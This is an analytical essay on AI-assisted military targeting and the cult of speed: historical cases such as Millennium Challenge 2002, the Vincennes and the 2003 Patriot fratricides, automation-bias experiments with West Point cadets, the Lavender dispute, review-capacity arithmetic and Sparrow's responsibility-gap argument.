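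Saving those nineteen minutes matters most when it brings the cycle below the time a target stays exposed. Suppose an enemy gun stays in place for ten minutes after firing. A shell fired back after five minutes, with a minute of flight, can hit the gun, but one fired after twenty lands in an empty field. Cutting the delay from five minutes to one adds much less, unless the enemy crew learns to leave after three. Against a trench, the difference between one minute and twenty hardly matters, because the trench will still be there.

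Russian artillery could also fire quickly. Jack Watling and colleagues at RUSI, a British defence institute, found in 2022 that it could fire within three to five minutes when a drone was watching the target, and took around half an hour when it relied on other sources. In June that year Vadym Skibitsky, the deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence, told the Guardian that Ukraine had one artillery piece for every 10 to 15 Russian ones. Within weeks Russia had taken Sievierodonetsk and Lysychansk. Ukraine's faster software may well have delayed the loss and helped Ukraine make better use of scarce shells, but it did not make up for its shortage of guns.

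### Where speed and information disappointed

In Millennium Challenge 2002, the US military tested many of its ideas about networks and rapid decisions in an exercise that cost about $250 million. An American force with advanced sensors and planning tools faced the forces of a fictional Persian Gulf state, commanded by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. When the Americans sent him an ultimatum, he concluded that they would attack, so he struck first. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger instead of radio, which the Americans could have intercepted, and overwhelmed their fleet with missiles and small boats. The simulated losses were sixteen or nineteen ships, depending on the account.

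The organizers refloated the fleet and continued because thousands of real troops were waiting to train and could not go home on the second day. They then restricted what Van Riper could do, such as by barring him from firing on some of the arriving aircraft, and he gave up his command in protest. The later American victory was largely scripted, so it is not evidence for or against the concepts. The first defeat is also limited evidence, since a simulation determined how many missiles would get through.

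Van Riper's success is stronger evidence against the value of networks than against the value of speed. Despite having far worse equipment, he decided faster than his opponents, as Boyd would have wanted. His opponents had more data but misjudged what he would do.

One concept in the exercise was effects-based operations. Planners would treat the enemy as a system of connected parts, work out which attacks would produce the desired behaviour and measure the results. If bombing a power station stops a railway, and stopping the railway makes the government negotiate, planners can attack the power station instead of the army. The second link is much less certain than the first, because the government may switch to lorries or become more determined.

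In August 2008 General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, ordered his command to stop using the concept of effects-based operations. He argued that it required unattainable knowledge of the enemy, assumed that planners could predict how people would react, and encouraged headquarters to micromanage. He still thought it useful for closed systems such as a power grid, where engineers can measure the effects. Air Force officers replied that the approach had worked in combat, especially in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Their examples are good evidence that attacking many connected targets at once can paralyse an army in the open, but much weaker evidence that planners can predict a government's decisions.

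In the wars after the September 2001 attacks, American networks often overloaded headquarters and failed at the front. During Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in March 2002, American forces watched a small valley intensively before entering it. The political scientist Stephen Biddle found that they still discovered fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before soldiers ran into them.

In 2003, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's battalion captured a bridge over the Euphrates on the way to Baghdad. According to David Talbot's 2004 article in MIT Technology Review, Marcone had a report of one Iraqi brigade approaching, but three came, with 25 to 30 tanks and thousands of soldiers. His battalion still beat them. The information network had failed, so better information cannot explain the victory. The likelier causes are armour, training and air support. A study that counted only American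 victories that year would have credited this one to the network.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the war in Iran, said AI helped commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* (2026). He later said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. The first day's strikes had killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran, now led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Despite its title, the article says former officials thought the software had largely done its job.

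Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". CNA's commentary *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war* gives a more physical explanation. Iran has too many drones in too many places, and mobile launchers for short-range missiles can survive even constant surveillance. Destroying 90 of 100 launchers is a great success by the usual count, but the remaining ten may be enough to keep tankers out of a narrow strait.

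### Why cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a general explanation for such disappointments in *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article in the journal International Security. They treat machine learning as a way to make prediction cheaper. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether a truck carries a missile launcher, and judgement means deciding what matters and how much. When something becomes cheaper, the things people need to use with it become more valuable, as cheap printers increase the demand for ink. Cheaper prediction should therefore make good data and judgement more valuable.

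Suppose destroying a launcher has a benefit *B*, and hitting an ordinary truck does a harm *C*. If the truck carries a launcher with probability *p*, an attack does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* must exceed *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the harm is nine times the benefit, this threshold is 90 per cent. If friendly aircraft are about to fly past and the benefit triples, the threshold falls to 75 per cent. Beside a school, where the harm might be 99 times the original benefit, it rises to 99 per cent.

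The software's figure of 96 per cent is a prediction, and it supports an attack in the first two situations but not in the third. Someone has to choose *B* and *C*, or at least decide which situation applies. A headquarters that assesses ten trucks a day can do this case by case. If software identifies a thousand, the headquarters needs either more people to judge them or rules written in advance and someone to notice when those rules no longer fit.

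Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work well where data are good and people agree on the aim, as in missile defence. If the data are good but the aim is disputed, people and machines have to work together. If the aim is clear but the data are poor, they warn of premature automation. Igloo White seems a good example, since everyone wanted to stop the trucks but the sensors could not count them. They also expect enemies to attack data and judgement directly, with decoys or by creating political disputes, which would make wars with AI long and confusing rather than short and robotic.

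Their theory explains why faster targeting might not bring better results in Iran, though one war cannot confirm it. Some decisions that now require judgement may also become predictable. Software could learn from a commander's past choices how much risk he accepts near a school, and apply that to new cases. But this works only while the new cases resemble the old ones and the commander still accepts the same risk. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) also argues that AI does not lessen the need for human judgement in this war.

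### Is command a problem that AI can solve?

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (Journal of Strategic Studies, 2024). They argue that command depends on abduction, or finding the best explanation for incomplete and puzzling evidence. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalizing from many past cases. In their view these are different kinds of reasoning, so neither more data nor more computing power will let AI command.

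Suppose an enemy column stops two kilometres from a bridge. Of 100 recorded columns that stopped, 80 were refuelling, so an inductive system puts the probability of refuelling at 80 per cent. A commander notices that the enemy's engineers moved upstream last night and that no fuel trucks are in sight. She concludes that the enemy plans to build its own bridge and that the column is there to distract her. No record of past halts contains that explanation, and an enemy who knew about the record would stop in the way that suggests refuelling.

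The argument is strong against software that matches the present to past wars, because wars are few and enemies adapt. It is less convincing as a claim about all AI, because language models can suggest explanations nobody listed beforehand. CSIS cites a former Maven technology chief who said that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. The quality of the suggestions matters more than whether they count as abduction. The DASH-3 result suggests that software can do part of a commander's planning at least as well as people, though only in a simulation where the organizers had set the aim.

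Human commanders also misinterpret evidence, as the defender in the river example did when sending more troops north. So the useful comparison is between commanders with and without software. Hunter and Bowen give good reasons to expect the software to fail when an enemy does something new, which is when a fast wrong answer would do the most damage.

### What supporters of speed can answer

The Hudson Institute article argues that AI can now process the reports that overloaded headquarters in Iraq and Afghanistan. But AI can't process reports that were never made, and no sensor had reported the hidden positions in Operation Anaconda or the brigades at Marcone's bridge.

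They can also point to targets that escaped because the attack came too late. CNA recalls a missile strike on a camp in Afghanistan, some years before September 2001, that Osama bin Laden was expected to visit. He had changed his plans by the time the missiles flew. Missiles can now adjust their course using live images, which might have made a big difference in that strike.

American special forces in Iraq provide a larger example. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded them, wrote that they increased their raids from about 18 a month in 2004 to about 300 in 2006, mainly by sharing intelligence faster and letting junior leaders decide. Documents found in one house led to another raid the same night, before the people named in them could hide. The faster pace, achieved with much the same force, badly damaged al-Qaeda in Iraq. But violence fell sharply only after 2007, when more American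 troops had arrived and many Sunni tribes had changed sides, so it is hard to tell how much the raids contributed.

Supporters could finally say that nobody should blame targeting software for a badly chosen war aim. This is a fair defence of the software, but it reduces the doctrine to a claim about engagements rather than wars. Allen expected faster decisions to cause the enemy's "moral collapse", and Iran's government has not collapsed so far. A supporter might answer that nine months is too short or that the United States was still not fast enough. Unless supporters state in advance how fast is fast enough, no lost or undecided war could count against the doctrine.

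### Separating tempo from firepower

Fast forces are usually also rich, well trained and heavily armed, so their victories are weak evidence that speed helped them win. The Air Force could better test the effect of speed by running one battle simulation in four versions, pairing a fast or slow planning cycle with many or few missiles. Crews would use the same software in every version, but in the slow ones it would hold back its plans for fifteen minutes. The delay would change speed without changing the quality of the plans, whereas DASH-3 changed both at once.

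Suppose the crews win 30 per cent of the battles when they are slow and have few missiles, 40 per cent when they are fast with few, 70 per cent when they are slow with many, and 90 per cent when they are fast with many. Speed then adds ten percentage points with few missiles and twenty with many, while missiles add forty or fifty. This result would support investing in faster software, but only after the force had enough missiles. The researchers would need several hundred battles of each version to distinguish 30 per cent reliably from 40, and crews could not play that many in two weeks. Computers could play most of the battles, and the researchers could use the crews to check whether people behave as modelled.

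The opposing commander must also be free to hide, deceive and adapt, as Van Riper was on the first day but not afterwards. The measure of success should be whether the crews achieved their mission, such as keeping a strait open, not how many targets they destroyed.

Wars can provide similar evidence if armies introduce software in stages. CSIS estimates that Maven has grown from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to roughly 80,000, so some units received it long before others. Comparing these units could be misleading if the best ones got it first. If an army chose the order by lot, it could compare units that had the software with similar units still waiting for it. For each attack, the army would need to record when someone found the target, how long it stayed in place, when the weapon arrived and what investigators later found there. It would also need to record targets that escaped and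 attacks that an officer cancelled after a closer look, because those show what a faster cycle gains and loses.

The Pentagon does not seem well prepared for such a study. CSIS notes that in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding its joint command-and-control programme and was not tracking progress towards specific goals. The auditors also found limited awareness within the department of the lessons from its own experiments.

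## Whether people can judge well at machine speed

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect human judgement to become more valuable as machines make prediction easier. But people can exercise that judgement only if they have enough time, information and attention, and most of the safeguards proposed for military AI rely on their having all three. The confirmation dialogue in Koch's demonstrator helps only if the user reads it, and the Pentagon, in demanding "appropriate levels of human judgment", assumes that the operator is in a position to judge. Accidents, a few experiments and some simple arithmetic explain fairly well how such judgement fails, but there is much less evidence on how to protect it.

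### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and recorded everything it displayed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could therefore compare the recorded data with the crew's memories almost second by second.

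Aegis measured an aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude, and registered the code sent by its transponder, a radio that answers queries automatically, but it did not identify the type of aircraft. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield, and an operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy". Another operator left a separate query device pointing at the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and it probably picked up a military code from a different aircraft on the ground. He announced that the airliner was an F-14, a type of fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. A colleague then put that label on the large screen in front of the captain.

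| | What the ship's system recorded | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Only a code that both civil and military aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Rising, from 11,230 feet at 16 miles to 12,950 feet at 10 miles | Falling |
| Speed | Rising slightly, from 371 to 385 knots | Rising |
| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

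Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, estimated that Captain Rogers knew of the possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, put the final window for a decision at under a minute. Rogers was also directing the gun battle. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that equipment fell over in the control room.

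Rogers relied on an experienced officer beside him to judge air threats. In the last minute and 40 seconds, this officer told him that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. The officer was passing on reports from a petty officer, who was shouting by the end. He did not look at the console directly in front of him, which showed the true altitude, and later explained that he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues. The airliner took a little under a minute to fly from 16 miles to 10, and climbed 1,720 feet in that time. If the officer had looked at the console twice, ten seconds apart, he would have seen that the aircraft had climbed about 300 feet. He did not have time to resolve every doubt, but he could have checked whether the aircraft was descending.

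Two medical specialists who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Once the petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he seems to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. Crew members' memories could be distorted in the same way. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the investigators found that the airliner passed through that height as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

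Some people judged the aircraft correctly. An officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said it might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Crew members on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had much the same radar data but were not in a gun battle, and they took the aircraft for a pilgrim flight.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an attacker can also climb or use a civil code, and the aircraft was flying straight at the ship without answering warnings. Crowe is right that correct data would not have given Rogers certainty. But the first report of a dive came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used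 only Aegis data.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. They write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the result. The US Department of Defense inquiry does not support this account, since Crowe stressed that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The crew hardly overruled the machine, because they listened to one another and did not look at it.

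### A Patriot crew with the wrong symbol on its screen

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base from Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried the object's transponder and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for such a missile, so they fired.

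It is less clear how long the battery's crew had to decide. A press report in the AI Incident Database says the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, when the missile hit it. That gives an idea of the scale, but it is not the time the crew had.

The battery's crew had made the check their procedures required, but getting no transponder reply was consistent with both a hostile missile and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power while appearing to the aircraft's crew to work normally. The battery was also without its normal communications, which made it harder to ask anyone else what was in the air.

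Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that several causes had combined. He named the failed transponder, rules of engagement that gave friendly aircraft too little protection, and the wide criteria for anti-radiation missiles in the Patriot's software (Caplin, 2004). The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710* lists eight contributory factors from the board's findings, including the Patriot crew's training and the doctrine on when to fire. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The board believed that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track.

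The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The two findings are compatible, because a crew can follow its procedures and still make a bad decision if they require only one check and that check can't distinguish a friend from an enemy.

Within about two weeks, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. That system had also misclassified an aircraft as a missile, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

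The crew of the Vincennes misreported an altitude that their equipment had recorded correctly, while the crew in Kuwait believed equipment that was wrong. Telling crews to trust their equipment more would have helped aboard the Vincennes but might have made the Kuwait error more likely. It would have been more useful to tell both crews to check one particular fact before firing, such as whether the aircraft was really descending, or whether the supposed missile was still flying like one ten seconds later.

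Accidents are a biased sample, though, because nobody appoints a board of inquiry when a crew correctly holds its fire. These cases can show how judgement fails, but not how often.

### What happens when people receive wrong advice

Experiments can provide the missing rates. The largest one on national security is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city dwellers.

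Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They compared its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide, first in five practice rounds and then in ten test rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. After answering, they received a suggestion and could change their answer, which let the researchers see what the advice changed. The suggestion came from a human analyst or an AI, and was right or wrong at random. The researchers described each source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. These combinations, plus a control condition with no suggestion, made nine conditions.

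People were more likely to change their answer when the adviser was supposedly well tested. The effect of knowing about AI was less straightforward. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the AI's advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. That last group was very small, as only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

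A sample of the general public is weak evidence about soldiers, so Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 18 per cent for the public and 8 per cent for the cadets.

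This is encouraging, and the researchers think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain it. But the cadets were also much better at the task. In untimed practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who cannot do a task have little reason to stick to their own answer. After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower. But the study compares two different groups three years apart, and the training was not assigned at random.

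The reported figures for algorithm aversion probably overstate distrust of AI. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. According to the study, these figures cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 702 members of the public, each with five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, would produce about 1,560 trials with advice, including those in which the AI agreed. The reported count is 1,592. For the cadets, the expected total is 524 and the reported count is 516. The counts therefore probably include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many of those who "rejected" correct advice simply kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed.

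Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials against 4.6), and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Listening more to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so a manufacturer that exaggerated its testing might win the same trust.

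The experiment probably also understates the danger from good software. Its AI was wrong about half the time, but an army would buy only a system that was usually right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality.

*Der Einsatz autonomer Waffensysteme aus psychologischer Perspektive* (Schaub, 2020) applies to weapons the "ironies" of factory automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Engineers automate a task because people do it badly, then ask the same people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. The operators also get whatever the engineers cannot automate, which is usually the hardest part. Operators of the most reliable systems need the most training, because they get no practice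 in normal use. A Patriot crew that has to intervene once in five years will be worse at it than a crew that intervenes every day.

There is still little evidence from serving officers. Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence of automation bias in a military population, but their subjects were cadets taking an online survey, where mistakes had no real consequences. The survey also could not measure errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that some military groups trusted AI in principle but took a conservative view of how to use and supervise it. Such attitudes are welcome but may not predict behaviour in combat, since the officer on the Vincennes would presumably also have agreed that the altitude should be checked.

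### The dispute over Lavender

Reviewing a long list of targets is a different problem from reacting to an approaching aircraft. The best-known dispute about such reviews concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the report, officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

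The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it was lawful.

Kahn and colleagues say it is "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds. They refer to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and suggest that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and do not examine the evidence in detail. Both explanations could be true, since commanders who accept more uncertainty may be satisfied with a shorter check.

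The officers had seen the work themselves, but they were anonymous and few. The military has an obvious interest in describing its reviews as thorough. Computer logs of when an analyst opened each file, what they looked at and when they approved it could largely settle how thorough the reviews were, but the military does not appear to have published these logs.

### Twenty reviewers and ten thousand targets

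A hypothetical calculation shows how quickly a review can become too short to be useful. Twenty reviewers each work 12 hours a day without a break, for a total of 14,400 minutes a day. Software nominates the targets, and 10 per cent of its nominations are wrong.

| Nominations a day | Time for each | Wrong nominations | Errors passed if reviewers catch 80 per cent | Errors passed if they catch 30 per cent |
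|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 minutes | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 86 seconds | 1,000 | 200 | 700 |

A reviewer with 14.4 minutes can compare two sources and perhaps phone someone, while one with 86 seconds has time to read a summary. If the shorter review time reduced the share of errors caught from 80 to 30 per cent, a tenfold increase in nominations would increase approved errors 35-fold, from 20 to 700. The drop to 30 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has published a curve that links review time to errors caught in military targeting.

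An army could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding fake nominations with known errors to the queue during exercises and varying the time allowed. Without such a test, a statement that a person approved every target is weak evidence that the targets are correct. In the example with 1,000 nominations, if reviewers approve all the correct ones, errors make up 2.2 per cent of the approved list at the higher catch rate and 7.2 per cent at the lower. Errors made up 10 per cent of the software's own list, so the weaker review removed less than a third of them.

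A shortage of time can also be a choice. Checking 1,000 names for 20 seconds each takes one person 5.6 hours, less than half a shift, so twenty reviewers working at that pace would leave most of their time unused. If they took ten days, they could give even 10,000 names 14.4 minutes each. A decision about a rocket cannot be delayed for ten days, but a decision about a name on a list often can, although the person may have moved by then and the reviewers would need to check the location again before an attack.

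Better software helps, but it also gives reviewers less practice at spotting errors, a problem that follows from Bainbridge's ironies. Suppose the error rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. At 1,000 nominations a day, the whole desk now receives about one error a day, and each reviewer sees one about every twenty days. Even if nobody ever catches it, one error a day is far better than twenty. But suppose the desk then uses the software in a new region, where people dress and travel differently, and the error rate returns to one in ten. Reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct nominations in a row are poorly prepared to notice. If they catch only 30 per cent of the errors, 70 a day will pass until someone discovers the change.

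### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training has the best evidence, though it is indirect. The West Point results are consistent with training being helpful, but the researchers did not compare trained and untrained cadets. Both accident inquiries suggest that training can also teach the wrong habit. The US Department of Defense found the Vincennes crew adequately trained for their mission, and the Patriot crew had learned to trust their system. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training or instructions to check a machine's output cannot by themselves prevent automation bias.

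The content of training probably matters more than its length. Fogarty proposed missile exercises in which some of the approaching drones would fly like airliners and send civil codes, so that crews would practise holding fire as well as firing. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Testing may screen out people who panic, but it would be less useful against scenario fulfillment, which can affect competent people who believe they are under attack.

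Changes to the display are easier to make. The large screens on the Vincennes could not show altitude in real time, so Rogers had to ask for it or look at a smaller readout he did not normally use. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screen and making the query device follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe suggested displaying whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These changes directly address the crew's mistakes. For AI advice, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as Kahn and colleagues summarize it, found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations could increase misplaced trust if they were too simple or too demanding, especially among people who knew little about AI.

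Neither the West Point study nor the inquiries tested a forced delay, during which the system does not accept approval, and the two accidents give conflicting evidence on whether one would help. The British board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. But when Rogers's adviser wanted to fire, with the aircraft 20 miles away, Rogers held off for about another minute and a half. In that time the reports he received got worse, because a false report that the aircraft was diving was added to the false identification.

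Delay therefore helps if new and accurate information arrives and someone looks at it. A useful delay would require the operator to enter a fact before the button works, such as the current altitude and whether it has risen in the past ten seconds. This would take a few seconds, which is too long for the gun crew with two thirds of a second per rocket, and people could come to do it without thinking. An experiment like Horowitz and Kahn's could easily test this requirement by giving one group a fixed wait, another a question about the tail shape and a third neither.

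A second reviewer can catch errors that the first misses, but the same twenty reviewers would then have to do twice as many reviews, leaving 7.2 minutes for each instead of 14.4. If each of two people still caught 80 per cent of errors independently, only 4 of 100 errors would get past both. If the shorter time reduced each person's catch rate to 50 per cent, the pair would catch 75 per cent, which is worse than the 80 per cent caught by one reviewer with the full time. The pair does better than one reviewer only if each person still catches more than 55 per cent.

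The two reviewers must also judge independently. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the petty officer's claim that the aircraft was descending, and the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that view separately. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer who sees the first one's approval, or the same high confidence score on the screen, may just agree. An army could hide the first decision from the second reviewer and show them the raw material before the software's conclusion. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings make this reasonable, but the military studies discussed here did not test it.

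An army could cap the number of nominations according to how long a careful review takes. If tests showed that one takes ten minutes, twenty reviewers could handle 1,440 nominations in a 12-hour day, and the system should stop at that number or the army should add people. Reviewing 10,000 would take 139 reviewers. Under a cap, some lawful targets will wait or escape, so commanders will want to raise it in a crisis, when reviewers are most tired. As with the other remedies, nobody appears to have published a trial showing where the cap should be. But a cap is the easiest of the remedies to inspect, because an auditor needs only the number of approvals and the hours worked.

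The remaining option is for people to limit a weapon's use before the mission, which van Diggelen and colleagues recommend and call "prior control". This is the best remedy in missile defence, where no amount of training will give a person enough time to decide, but none of the studies discussed here tested whether people decide better in advance.

Fogarty proposed a limit of this kind after the Vincennes disaster. He wanted the United States to tell Iran that it would presume aircraft over the Gulf harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet, so that airliners could climb before crossing the water. Crist rejected the message because officials were already handling the matter through the International Civil Aviation Organization. The proposal would have replaced a judgement made in under a minute with a fixed rule that airlines and navies could plan around, but it would also have left every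 lower aircraft under suspicion.

The Patriot's criteria show how this approach can fail. People chose them long before the war, under no time pressure, and still made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. An early decision can be just as bad as a hurried one, and it affects every engagement until someone corrects it. But engineers can test an early decision before anyone's life depends on it. For the Patriot, they could have run recorded flights of friendly aircraft through the criteria, with the transponder data removed, and counted how many the software classified as missiles.

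## Who is responsible when an automated attack goes wrong

The more of an attack people decide in advance, as they did with the Patriot's criteria, the harder it is to say afterwards which of them should be held responsible. Sparrow (2007) goes further in *Killer Robots*, arguing that if weapons become autonomous enough, it will be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what the weapons do, and that armies should therefore not use them.

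### The argument for a responsibility gap

Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The aircraft recognized the situation and had a reason to attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom a court should try here. The argument has five premises, the last of them unstated:

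1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, because they could neither predict nor control the weapon's choices.
3. The commanding officer cannot, because the officer did not control them either.
4. The machine cannot, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. If nobody takes responsibility for killing people, Sparrow writes, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are also entitled to know who decided and why, and the law cannot deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents. The premise rules out only weapons that typically cause deaths for which nobody is responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines are among them.

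In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target. They may have warned the army that this sometimes happens, in which case the army takes on the risk. A weapon that learns may also do things they never expected, and Sparrow compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

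Commanders are harder to excuse. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for them. But an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, is supposed to choose its own targets, and the more it does so, the less the officer controls the result.

Punishing a machine would require making it suffer in a way that people can take seriously. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person in danger. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to blame.

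He did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached this stage, and the argument does not fully fit those of 2026 either, since a drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has not chosen to kill the driver for reasons of its own. But he also describes a pilot who fires because AI software has marked an aircraft as hostile, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the marking was wrong. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) likewise finds a gap in criminal law both when a person relies on an algorithm and when the algorithm acts by itself. This version of the problem arises whenever people cannot check the software in time.

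### Commanders, shared responsibility and states

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Even if an officer does not control what a weapon selects, the officer still decides whether to release it. An officer who knows that 2 per cent of missions end in a wrongful attack is responsible for taking that risk, whether or not the mission goes wrong.

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, and that nobody may use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they will use it. Sparrow thinks an unpredictable weapon reduces the commander's responsibility, but Filler thinks the commander is at fault for choosing such a weapon. Filler's position is more convincing, because under Sparrow's, officers could escape blame by choosing the least predictable weapon available.

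Still, taking a risk is not the same as killing someone on purpose, and a 2 per cent risk may be reasonable. But if an army flies 500 such missions, it should expect about ten wrongful attacks. Each officer sees only a small risk, while the official who approved the programme can foresee that total. Sparrow's list of candidates leaves that official out, so the unstated fifth premise is also doubtful.

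In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke looks for responsibility across the whole chain of command. Filler holds developers responsible for the foreseeable limits and biases of their design, operators for judging the situation, commanders for authorizing the weapon's use, and states for the laws and institutions around it.

Shared responsibility can also become an excuse. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that when designers, data engineers, military controllers and politicians share responsibility, perhaps none of them is fully responsible for the act, and the state can blame the algorithm. The source is a polemical essay, not an official inquiry, but the incentive it describes is real. Sharing responsibility works better if the army records each person's share before the attack.

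Other philosophers suggest that someone of high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. A minister who did this would have to explain any deaths and perhaps resign. But a court could hardly convict the minister of murder for deaths he or she neither intended nor foresaw.

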